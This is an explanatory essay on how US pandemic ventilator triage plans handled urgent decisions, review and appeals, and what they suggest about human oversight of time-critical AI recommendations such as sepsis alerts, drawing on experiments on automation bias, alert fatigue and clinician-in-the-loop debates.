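# What pandemic ventilator triage committees teach about time-critical AI oversight

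## Ventilator shortages, triage committees and urgent AI advice

Ventilator triage is how a hospital decides which patients will receive a mechanical ventilator when it cannot provide one to everyone who needs it. Before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, state governments and hospitals in the United States wrote detailed plans for making these decisions. Most of the state plans with step-by-step rules moved the decision from the bedside doctor to a triage officer, a senior doctor who was not treating the patients concerned. Where staffing allowed, a nurse, an administrator or an ethicist would join the officer to form a triage team, which the public loosely called a triage committee.

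When a patient cannot breathe, a mistaken decision can kill, but so can a delay, and someone has to answer for the result afterwards. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now put people in a similar position, because their advice is useful only if someone acts on it within minutes or hours. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people can check, change, stop or later answer for what an AI system does. It is hard to organise when a proper check takes longer than the emergency allows. Hospital planners had worked on this problem of limited time for more than a decade before COVID-19.

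### The shortage that hospitals expected

A ventilator moves air in and out of the lungs of a patient in respiratory failure, who cannot breathe well enough to get sufficient oxygen into the blood. *Ventilator/Ventilator Support*, a patient guide from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, compares the machine to a bellows. Staff set how often it pushes air and how much it delivers, through a mask or, for sicker patients, a breathing tube. They reduce the support step by step as the patient recovers.

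Doctors can often postpone a scarce treatment or find a substitute for it, but they can rarely do either with ventilation. In a March 2020 passage reproduced in the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics' *The Toughest Triage*, Robert Truog, Christine Mitchell and George Daley pointed out that there is usually only limited time to save a patient whose breathing is failing. A patient who depends fully on a ventilator will usually die within minutes of losing it.

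That same week, federal inspectors telephoned administrators at 323 American hospitals for *Hospital Experiences Responding to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a survey by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). Administrators expected a surge of patients to overwhelm them and said they might run out of ventilators and other supplies. Some were buying equipment from suppliers they had not vetted, and some were training anaesthesiologists and other staff to help care for ventilated patients. They also complained that federal, state and local authorities were giving them changing and sometimes inconsistent guidance. Hospitals were already short of test supplies and protective equipment, but most of what administrators said about ventilators was a forecast.

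If such a forecast came true, a hospital would move to crisis standards of care, which are rules that change how it treats patients once demand exceeds what it can supply. The Institute of Medicine (2009), which advised the US government on health, defined crisis standards as a substantial change in usual operations that a widespread or catastrophic disaster makes necessary and that a state government formally declares. The declaration brings into force legal powers and protections for the people who then have to allocate scarce treatment. The Institute's committee added that a disaster changes doctors' working conditions but not their ethical duties.

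### How the plans came to be written

The American plans grew out of fear of influenza. In March 2006, as a dangerous strain of bird flu spread across the Eastern Hemisphere, New York's health department asked the state's Task Force on Life and the Law, an advisory body on medical ethics, to convene a group on ventilators. The group produced a draft for public comment, *Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (NYS Workgroup on Ventilator Allocation in Influenza Pandemic, 2007).

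The planners thought rationing might be unavoidable because a pandemic could require more ventilators than New York had available. Its acute care hospitals had about 6,100, of which 85 per cent were in use on an ordinary day, leaving 915. A pandemic like those of 1957 and 1968 would put 2,171 influenza patients on ventilators at the peak, 1,256 more than the available machines could serve. A pandemic like that of 1918 would require 17,844 ventilators at once, a shortfall of 16,929. The state was buying 850 more, enough to close most of the smaller gap but almost none of the larger one. The workgroup doubted that buying thousands more would save additional lives, because there would be too few trained people to run them.

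The members then had to decide when a hospital could take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, which is called reallocation. Two doctors, John Hick and Daniel O'Laughlin, had proposed allowing this even when the first patient was stable or improving, if another patient had a better prognosis. The workgroup accepted reallocation from patients with the highest probability of dying, but rejected a continual competition in which each new arrival could displace someone already in treatment. The members argued that a doctor could not go on acting for an individual patient if that patient's treatment depended mainly on who else arrived. They preferred the approach of a 2006 Ontario protocol, in which a patient kept or lost the ventilator according to the patient's own progress.

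They also acknowledged that nobody had tried their recommendations in a real emergency, which was one reason they issued them as voluntary guidelines. A binding regulation would be slow to change when doctors learned more about the disease.

Two years later a different influenza virus, H1N1, did cause a pandemic. The Institute of Medicine's committee, whose deadline left time for only one four-day meeting, found that some states had made considerable progress on crisis plans while many had only just begun. It recommended that every state build its plan around the same five elements: an ethical basis, public engagement, legal authority, clear triggers and lines of responsibility, and evidence-based clinical procedures.

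New York meanwhile revised its draft, holding 13 focus groups in 2011 and convening new clinical panels. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) added separate protocols for children and newborns. The Task Force's main goal was still to save the most lives, but it now defined survival as getting through the immediate illness, so that triage officers would not have to guess how many years a patient had left. The guidelines remained voluntary.

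When COVID-19 arrived, the ideas were well developed, but many hospitals had no written policy of their own. *Ventilator Triage Policies During the COVID-19 Pandemic at U.S. Hospitals* (2020) reports a survey of bioethics programme directors, published online that April. Of the 67 who replied, 36 said their hospital did not yet have a policy, even though these hospitals had academic ethicists close at hand. At state level, Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found public guidance in only 26 states, with large differences between them. Hospitals in a hurry borrowed from others, and the University of Pittsburgh published a model policy for them to use. Suresh, in *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?*, an announcement on the website of the university's affiliated hospital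 system, reported that hundreds of hospitals were adopting it or preparing to do so. By June 2023, Ennis, Riggan and colleagues (2023), in *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity*, found state-endorsed, step-by-step triage procedures in 32 of the 52 jurisdictions they searched (the states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico).

Hospitals used very few of these plans in full. In July 2020, Han and Koch wrote in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* that no state or hospital had officially needed to allocate ventilators by the score central to most plans. Both had worked on the New York guidelines, so they had good reason to look for a case. *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity* reports that widespread scarcity generally came later, in the second year of the pandemic. Even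 then, activation was uneven. Alaska put its crisis standards into effect, but New York never activated its ventilator guidelines.

Much of the evidence consists of written policies, which record what planners intended. Some comes from rehearsals. *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations* reports interviews with 41 triage team members after exercises in Washington State. The participants described struggling with clinical uncertainty and with a task that could conflict with their professional values, even though no real patient's treatment depended on their choices. Computer simulations can estimate how many patients would survive under different rules, but not whether a tired doctor would follow them. Accounts of triage policies in actual use are the scarcest evidence and usually the most valuable.

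### One patient's path through a typical plan

Nearly every plan contains a scoring rule, a formula that planners fix before the emergency to turn facts about a patient into a priority. The rule usually includes the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which measures how badly six organ systems are failing: the lungs, liver, brain, kidneys, blood clotting and blood pressure. Each system adds 0 to 4 points, so the total ranges from 0, when all six work normally, to 24, when all six have life-threatening failure. In the Ontario protocol, patients with a first score of 7 or less had the highest priority for intensive care, those with 8 to 11 had intermediate priority, and those above 11 would receive other care, including palliative care. Of the 26 distinct policies that the bioethics programme survey collected, 21 used a scoring system, and 20 of those used some version of SOFA.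 How well SOFA predicts death is disputed.

The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), an updated version of the model policy, describes triage from a patient's arrival to the later review of decisions. If a bus driver arrives struggling to breathe while the policy is in force, emergency staff stabilise her as they would on any other day, and they may put her on a ventilator temporarily so that the triage officer has time to assess her. The officer tries to finish within 90 minutes of staff recognising that she will probably need intensive care. If her risk of dying in hospital is 60 per cent, she gets 3 points, on a scale where fewer points mean higher priority. An end-stage illness likely to kill her within a year would add 4, but she has none, and she loses a point because her job is essential and exposes her to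 infection, which leaves her with 2. At least twice a day, hospital leaders and triage officers decide which scores qualify for treatment, and if the limit is 3 she keeps the ventilator for a time trial, a set period after which the triage team reassesses her. She continues if she is improving, but the team can withdraw the ventilator if she is much worse and others are waiting. Her family or her own doctor can appeal to a triage review committee, which is independent of both the triage team and the staff treating her. Three members are enough to make a final decision, by majority vote and by telephone if necessary, and they must do so before the delay harms patients who are waiting. Later, an outside team examines the decisions for errors and for unequal effects on different groups of patients.

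Triage plans differ in which severity score they use and who makes the decision. Pittsburgh itself had come to prefer the LAPS2 severity score to SOFA. Only half of the 26 hospital policies in the 2020 survey required or recommended that the people making triage decisions have no part in the patient's direct care. *Developing a Thai national critical care allocation guideline during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that guides from Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Belgium and Germany left the decision with the treating team.

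### Review before, during and after action

Review before action happens while the decision is still a proposal. One form is the real-time appeal, which someone decides before the hospital carries out the triage decision. Another is the narrower check that Pittsburgh allows on a first allocation, where the only ground for appeal is an error in the score or a tiebreaker, and the team responds by recalculating the score. Review at this stage can still save the person concerned, but the delay burdens whoever is waiting.

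Review during action happens after treatment has begun but while people can still change course. The bus driver's temporary ventilation and her time trial are both examples. The hospital starts ventilation, which it can reverse, and uses the time gained to find out more. The method has limits, because each machine in temporary use is unavailable to someone else, and because withdrawing a ventilator is far harder on patients, families and staff than never starting it.

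Retrospective review examines decisions that the hospital has already carried out. It can reveal a faulty rule or a careless officer, but too late to help the patient whose case exposed the fault.

New York's planners disagreed about whether to allow appeals in real time. In 2007 some members of the workgroup wanted them, preferably heard by several people who had taken no part in the original decision. Others feared that appeals would delay triage enough to make the system unworkable and draw staff into heated arguments they had no time for. As an alternative, the workgroup discussed a daily retrospective review of every triage decision, which would keep officers accountable but not change individual outcomes. The draft left the matter open. By 2015 the Task Force had settled on what Han and Koch describe as a hybrid. It allowed real-time appeals only for procedural or technical faults,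 such as a decision to withdraw a ventilator without considering all the relevant clinical criteria, and required periodic retrospective review of all cases. This compromise reserves real-time appeals for errors that a reviewer can confirm quickly and leaves arguments about the rules themselves to the slower review.

### Time-critical AI recommendations

A time-critical recommendation is advice that loses its value, or lets harm occur, if people review it at length before acting. One example is a hospital deterioration alert, in which a program monitors the pulse, breathing, blood pressure and test results of patients on an ordinary ward, estimates which of them are likely to become dangerously ill in the next few hours, and prompts a nurse or doctor to act. If a committee waits until the next morning to consider the alert, it may be too late to help the patient. But following an alert without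 checking it can lead staff to give unnecessary treatment or take them away from someone sicker.

The other example comes from computer security. A monitoring program detects what looks like an intruder copying files from a company's server and recommends disconnecting the machine. The company may lose more data every minute it waits. If the program is wrong, disconnecting the server may itself cause harm by stopping payments or cutting off a service customers depend on.

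People can make checks at the same three points in these cases. A nurse can examine the patient before calling the emergency team. A security engineer can first block the server's outside connections but keep it running, then restore the connections if the traffic turns out to be harmless. A hospital or company can later review a month of alerts, including the ones staff ignored.

Neither example has to involve scarcity, whereas in ventilator triage giving a machine to one patient may mean refusing it to another. The check can also differ. A second doctor with the same test results can add up a SOFA score by hand and see within minutes whether the first doctor made a mistake. Many AI systems combine hundreds of measurements in ways that nobody at the bedside can retrace, so the quick recalculation that Pittsburgh's first appeal depends on may not be possible. The nurse can look at the patient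 and judge whether the alert seems right, but this is a different and less certain test.

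## How people review AI recommendations under time pressure

People who check AI advice in an emergency department often have far less time than the 90-minute target that Pittsburgh's policy sets for its triage officers. A triage nurse has three to five minutes to review a patient's complaint, vital signs and history and decide how urgent the case is, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. If an AI recommendation arrives during those minutes, the nurse has to judge that as well.

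A nurse's review of AI advice can fail for several reasons. The nurse may accept wrong advice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. After many false alerts, the nurse may ignore a true one (alert fatigue). The nurse may be unable to tell whether the advice is right, or may think it wrong but not feel free to refuse it. A hospital needs to know which of these is happening, because sending fewer alerts will not help a nurse who is afraid to overrule the system.

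Judging a reviewer requires knowing both the share of wrong advice they catch and the share of right advice they reject. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but get no benefit from the system.

### Accepting wrong advice

Three experiments from 2025 come close to the situation of a busy clinician reviewing an urgent recommendation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI recommendation, and chose again. They then said whether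 they would stop a machine from automatically giving the recommended dose. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, including two dangerous ones for each doctor.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested decisions about badly injured patients. Thirty-five surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians from six American health systems worked through simulated cases while a clock counted down, deciding whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical procedure. In half of the cases, a simulated AI system made recommendations after the spoken description of the patient ended. A quarter of these recommendations were wrong.

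The largest of the three, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), was an online survey of 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. Each participant chose treatments for patients in three written cases without AI and then six with it. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, and the clinicians had to decide whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure or steroids for chronic lung disease. The AI predictions came from a real model, and three of the six cases were drawn from a set chosen because the model had made mistakes on them.

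| Experiment | Time for each case | Wrong advice not followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | About 7 minutes, no time pressure | 83% | 29% |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | Countdown, length varied by case | 51% (36 of 71) | 34% (69 of 203) |
| Jabbour and colleagues | About 2 minutes | About 50% | Outside the main analysis |

The doctors with seven minutes did best, but the tasks differed, so this does not prove that more time improves checking. Festor and colleagues used extreme doses as their dangerous advice and acknowledged that this could overstate how often doctors would stop it. Their abstract gives a higher figure, 92 per cent, which also counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. On a real ward, asking helps only if a senior colleague is free. Some rejections of safe advice may also have been reasonable, since nobody knows the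 best doses in sepsis and the participants chose widely different ones from identical information.

Without AI, the clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 per cent of the time on the same difficult cases. Wrong AI predictions lowered this to the 50 per cent reported in the survey. The clinicians gave more unnecessary treatments and left out more necessary ones.

In the trauma experiment, many participants hardly reviewed the advice. In a third of the decisions, they had answered and moved on before it appeared. Wrong recommendations appeared in time on 71 occasions, and on 55 of these the participant had already chosen an answer and kept it. That answer was right 29 times and wrong 26 times. Participants switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong recommendation only twice. The 51 per cent in the table therefore mostly measures how well these clinicians decided unaided. They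 still did better overall in the cases with recommendations, getting 64 to 68 per cent right compared with about 56 per cent without AI, and they took no longer.

Mastrianni and colleagues review earlier experiments with non-experts that suggest an explanation. People with less time were less likely to move far enough away from a wrong AI prediction shown at the start of a task. They were also less likely to change their minds when they saw the AI's advice after making their own decision. Time pressure seems to make people stick with the first judgement, whether it was the AI's or their own.

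Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on experts in pathology, where the work is less urgent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, they asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. Half of the images had a time limit. Wrong AI advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of about 7 per cent. These errors were no more frequent under the time limit, but they were larger. Participants gave the AI estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, and more weight under time pressure.

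Training only partly protects people from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases, or about 12 minutes each, and could consult suggestions from the chatbot ChatGPT-4o. Doctors who received unaltered suggestions scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3 per cent. The chatbot is now old, but the experiment measured how doctors respond to errors, which newer systems also make.

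Experience helps more, though not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier mammography study in which 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which built up their trust, and then 40 more, 12 of them wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

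In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice overall and more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. The dermatologists may have been able to tell the difference because they were specialists classifying images.

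### Sepsis alerts and alert fatigue

Hospitals already use AI for urgent advice about sepsis, which doctors treat more successfully when they start early. The simplest programs calculate risk from a few routine measurements. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes one in a 255-bed community hospital that used six clinical variables and screened every inpatient automatically. A more complex system in Singapore also analysed doctors' notes, and its developers trained and tested it on 114,602 of them.

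Such a program raises an alert when a patient's calculated risk passes a threshold. Developers have reported warnings 4 to 12 hours before staff recognised the sepsis, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. The nurse or doctor who receives the alert then has to decide whether the patient may have sepsis. If so, staff take blood to test for bacteria and measure lactate, which rises when the organs are short of oxygen, and they start intravenous fluids and broad-spectrum antibiotics.

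An alert can also speed up these steps for patients who don't need them. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a system that paged doctors when a patient with suspected sepsis was about to miss the three-hour target for treatment. More patients got the full set of treatments on time. But doctors often stopped the antibiotics early and blood cultures often came back negative, which suggests some of these patients did not need the treatment.

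The clearest evidence of what alerts achieve comes from two randomised trials in emergency departments, both reported in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review. One followed 598 patients with sepsis at a single centre, where an alert in the electronic record also notified a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. The second trial, in a Thai hospital, compared 256 patients whose doctors received alerts with 318 whose doctors did not. In the alert group, 68.4 per cent got antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1 per cent in the other group.

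When comparing one patient with sepsis and one without, the Thai model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 93 per cent of the time. Yet the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Staff in that hospital were already quick, so even an accurate warning could save little time.

Evidence about deaths is less certain. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitored 590,736 patients at five American hospitals and flagged 6,877 patients with sepsis before they had received antibiotics. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert went unanswered. The comparison was not randomised, so the difference may have other causes. A ward too busy to answer an alert may also be too busy to give good care, and staff may respond differently to patients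 whose symptoms are confusing.

In *From AUC to Action*, a letter to an emergency medicine journal, Kshatri (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies in which alert systems were associated with a 19 per cent lower risk of death. Kshatri argues that hospitals should judge an alert by whether it makes care faster and safer without causing too many alarms or too much treatment, rather than by how well the model ranks patients. Developers often evaluate only the ranking. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of the 11 emergency studies it reviewed had measured effects on real patients or their care.

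The Epic Sepsis Model was already widely used in hospitals when an early independent test found that it performed poorly. It detected 33 per cent of the patients who had sepsis, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct, so a nurse would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Alert fatigue is easy to understand at that rate, because a busy nurse who has seen seven false alerts out of the last eight has some reason to finish the current task before checking the next alert. The results are weak evidence about the systems that hospitals are installing now.

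It is harder to establish how often alert fatigue makes staff miss a true sepsis alert. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, lists false alarms and repeated alerts among the factors that determine whether an alert system works, because they interrupt staff and reduce their trust. In the TREWS study, clinicians left some correct alerts unanswered for hours, but the study does not show whether they were tired of alerts, were busy with someone sicker, or had looked at the patient and disagreed. The evidence for alert fatigue is therefore weaker than the evidence for automation bias, which experimenters can measure by planting wrong advice and counting who follows it.

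### Lacking the information to judge

Festor and colleagues gave their doctors eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the 38. The doctors looked at the AI screen 37 per cent more when the recommendation was dangerous than when it was safe. But they did not look any more at the explanations on that screen, or go back to the chart and the monitor to find out what was wrong. They seem to have decided by noticing that the dose was far from what they would have given.

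This method works for an extreme dose, but some errors cannot be detected from a single case. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises an article by Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, who describes a program that learned to detect pneumonia from X-rays. It did well at the hospital where its developers had trained it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the hospital's surroundings rather than of the disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray could not have discovered this, even with an hour to spare, because it required comparing results for many patients across several hospitals.

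Designers have tried hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong. About half of the clinicians in the survey by Jabbour and colleagues used a system that replaced doubtful predictions with the message "the model defers to you". Before starting, they had to confirm that they understood the message was not an opinion about the patient. Unnecessary treatment fell back to its rate without AI, but the clinicians failed to give a necessary treatment 42 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, or thought mainly about the diseases for which they could still see a prediction.

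Participants who had used decision-support tools before showed almost none of this effect. They were also more likely to be physicians and tended to be older, so familiarity with the tools may not be the reason. The experiment also gave the method an advantage, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to hide. A real system would have to estimate which of its own predictions were wrong.

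### Lacking the authority to refuse

Junior doctors in particular may doubt a recommendation and still hesitate to reject it. One surgical trainee in a study by Mastrianni and colleagues described being "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency, assuming its developers had trained it on the best standard of care. Other participants worried that ignoring a recommendation would make colleagues distrust them or lead to legal trouble. Another trainee disagreed, pointing out that doctors already use their clinical judgement to overrule test results.

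*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, 2026) describes the consequences a doctor can face for rejecting an AI recommendation. A specialist examines a patient's thyroid lump by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the result may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient, and if the tool turns out to be right, the doctor may be liable for a delayed diagnosis. A doctor who is short of time therefore has a strong reason to accept the AI's result.

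Pressure from colleagues can have a similar effect. Each doctor in the mock ward had two dangerous cases, and in one of them the researcher playing the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Nearly all held firm, but two junior doctors who had decided to stop a dangerous dose then let it go ahead. Two is a small number, and the trauma clinicians described what they feared rather than what they had done. None of the experiments here measured how often staff carry out a recommendation they believe is wrong.

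The best-known account of rapid approval outside medicine comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They said the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence behind each name.

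The army rejected this description. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the army's own rules. The two accounts conflict over what the system did and how carefully people checked it. If the officers were right, the check could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man marked by mistake. Giving the officers several minutes would have changed little unless they could also see the underlying intelligence and refuse the target.

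### The argument over the clinician in the loop

American and European regulators and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call this a flawed solution. They argue that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that it assumes people already working at the limits of their time and attention can also detect the errors of a system whose workings they cannot see. A *Lancet* viewpoint the following month reached a similar conclusion. It described the oversight as "symbolic rather than substantive", as quoted in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a notice from a health information forum.

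According to The Regulatory Review, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians narrow, clearly defined checking duties in the short term, with training and support. In the longer term, Price would have regulators test medical AI on the assumption that clinicians will supervise it very little, and have experts audit random samples of its work.

AI performance has strengthened the argument that a reviewer who overrules a machine may do more harm than good if the machine is better at the task. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors had an hour for up to six written cases. Those with a chatbot scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In emergency diagnosis, Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in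 ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67 per cent of cases and physicians in 55 per cent.

Even in the favourable trauma experiment, clinicians who could use the AI's recommendations did worse than if they had followed every one. The researchers had set the simulated AI to be right 75 per cent of the time. Clinicians who could use its recommendations were right about two-thirds of the time, which was still better than clinicians without them.

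The best reply is that average accuracy on written cases is the wrong test of a safeguard. If a machine had carried out every recommendation in the mock intensive care ward, it would have given all 76 dangerous doses. The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of them. They could also examine the patient, played by a mannequin, and ask the nurse questions. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), published by *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, accepts that AI alone can beat doctors who use the same AI, but points out that the studies showing this isolate one part of a doctor's work, and calls for studies with real patients.

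There is also evidence that the right pairing of people and AI helps. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency specialists scored 42.6 points higher on subtle cases of a collapsed lung with AI assistance than without it. That result does not show that they did better than the AI would have alone. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did worse than whichever was better alone, but where people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either.

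This result partly reconciles the two sides. Reviewers are most likely to improve on a recommendation when they have information the system lacks, such as how the patient looks or that a sensor has come loose. A reviewer who has only the same numbers as the system, and less time to consider them, can add much less. As models improve, people will outperform them on fewer tasks, so a hospital cannot assume that a check that helped with one system will help with its successor.

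Researchers have tried to specify what a useful check requires. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives an overlapping list and adds that reviewers must be in control of their own actions, which a very tired person may not be, and must want to do the job properly.

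*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. A record that a doctor approved every recommendation does not meet this standard. The paper also divides oversight between people. A radiologist might correct one report in real time, while developers look for a decline in accuracy over weeks and a compliance officer checks that the hospital is meeting its obligations. The X-ray program that had learned the wrong features is a problem for the developers, who can see results from many patients. The radiologist cannot see those results, so a hospital that makes the radiologist responsible for such errors creates what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control.

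People find it hard to check everything even when the stakes are low. Faas and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to supervise an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades and the kinds of mistakes they had learned to expect from the system.

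## When the emergency procedure is switched on

Reviewers who cannot check everything have to choose what to check, and hospital planners made part of that choice in advance by keeping triage teams out of ordinary care. Doctors would go on deciding in the usual way who got an intensive care bed until someone recognised a crisis and started the emergency procedure. Only then would the scoring rule, the triage officer and the appeals committee come into use. In 2020 and 2021, some hospitals ran desperately short of beds, staff or equipment without anyone starting the procedure.

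### What has to happen first

*US Clinicians' Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care* summarises the Institute of Medicine's framework, in which a hospital under growing pressure passes through three stages. At conventional capacity, it provides normal care. At contingency capacity, it adapts and redistributes its resources, but its care still works as well as usual. It reaches crisis capacity when it can no longer maintain that standard, and a triage team then starts allocating treatment to bring the greatest benefit to patients as a whole.

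The University of Pittsburgh policy sets two conditions for starting triage. First, demand must exceed critical care capacity, or be about to, even though the hospital has taken every appropriate step to expand it. Second, robust efforts to transfer patients to other hospitals in the region must have failed. ASPR TRACIE, the US health department's information centre on emergency preparedness, lists only three things a hospital can do in a shortage: move patients out, bring staff and supplies in, or allocate what it has. Pittsburgh's conditions allow the third only after the hospital has tried the first two.

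The transfer condition replaced a requirement, in the University of Pittsburgh version of April 2020, that a regional authority declare a public health emergency. Such a declaration does not show that a particular hospital or its neighbors are full. Failed transfers are better evidence of a shortage, and hospital staff can gather this evidence by telephone.

Establishing that demand is about to exceed capacity is harder, because staff can count free beds and ventilators but have to predict how many patients will arrive. Pittsburgh's hospital leaders also use predictions for the next several days to decide which priority scores will qualify for treatment. If they overestimate the number of patients, they may refuse a ventilator to someone they could have treated.

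Many other plans left the decision to the state government. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* (Hick, Hanfling and colleagues, 2021), a review published by the National Academy of Medicine, traced this to an assumption that ventilators and other life-saving resources would all run short at about the same time. In the pandemic, shortages came and went, often affecting one resource or one hospital at a time. The review found that statewide triggers, such as having no intensive care beds left, had generally failed. Either hospitals found ways to treat more patients after passing the limit, or some had passed it while others had not.

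### New York without a declaration

New York never put its 2015 guidelines into force. The governor was responsible for declaring that crisis standards applied, as Fins (2023) explains in *COVID-19 and Clinical Ethics*. Joseph Fins, a doctor, served on the task force that wrote the guidelines and chaired the ethics committee at a large Manhattan hospital during the first surge. The guidelines had been public for more than four years when reporters asked about triage that spring, but Governor Andrew Cuomo answered "there's no protocol", and a health department spokesperson said "we have no guidelines", according to *No protocol and no liability* (Caraccio, White and Jotwani, 2020).

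The health department had discussed using them. Fins recalls talks in March 2020 about adapting the plan, which called for reassessing patients every two or three days. That suited influenza, but a COVID-19 patient could need a ventilator for a month. The talks were moving towards longer intervals, with further changes as data came in. The department then issued nothing and never explained why. Fins suggests that officials found it politically easier to add capacity than to admit a shortage, and that they may have doubted whether SOFA worked for the new disease. Some people also objected that triage rules would discriminate against disabled people. Fins thought unregulated triage was a greater danger to them, because nobody would be checking it for bias.

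Hospitals had told the state's planners years earlier that they would rather follow state guidance than write their own. According to the bioethicist Martin Strosberg, Ellis Hospital in Schenectady assembled a planning team by mid-March, coordinated with its neighbours and adopted a policy based on the 2015 guidelines, with an independent triage committee. But the policy could take effect only after the state acted. Ellis never ran out of ventilators, beds or staff, so the delay did not harm its patients.

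New York City was under far greater strain. At the peak in early April, its hospitals were admitting about 1,650 new patients a day. Fins's hospital expanded from 100 intensive care beds to 230, and hospitals in the city adapted some ventilators to support two patients at once. Staff still had to ration. When Fins's hospital had only three days' supply of dialysis fluid, its kidney specialists asked the ethics service whether to give full treatment to the patients most likely to survive or reduced treatment to more people. The ethicists recommended reduced treatment for more people, in the hope that new supplies would arrive. The decision was improvised, but the specialists had at least asked for advice.

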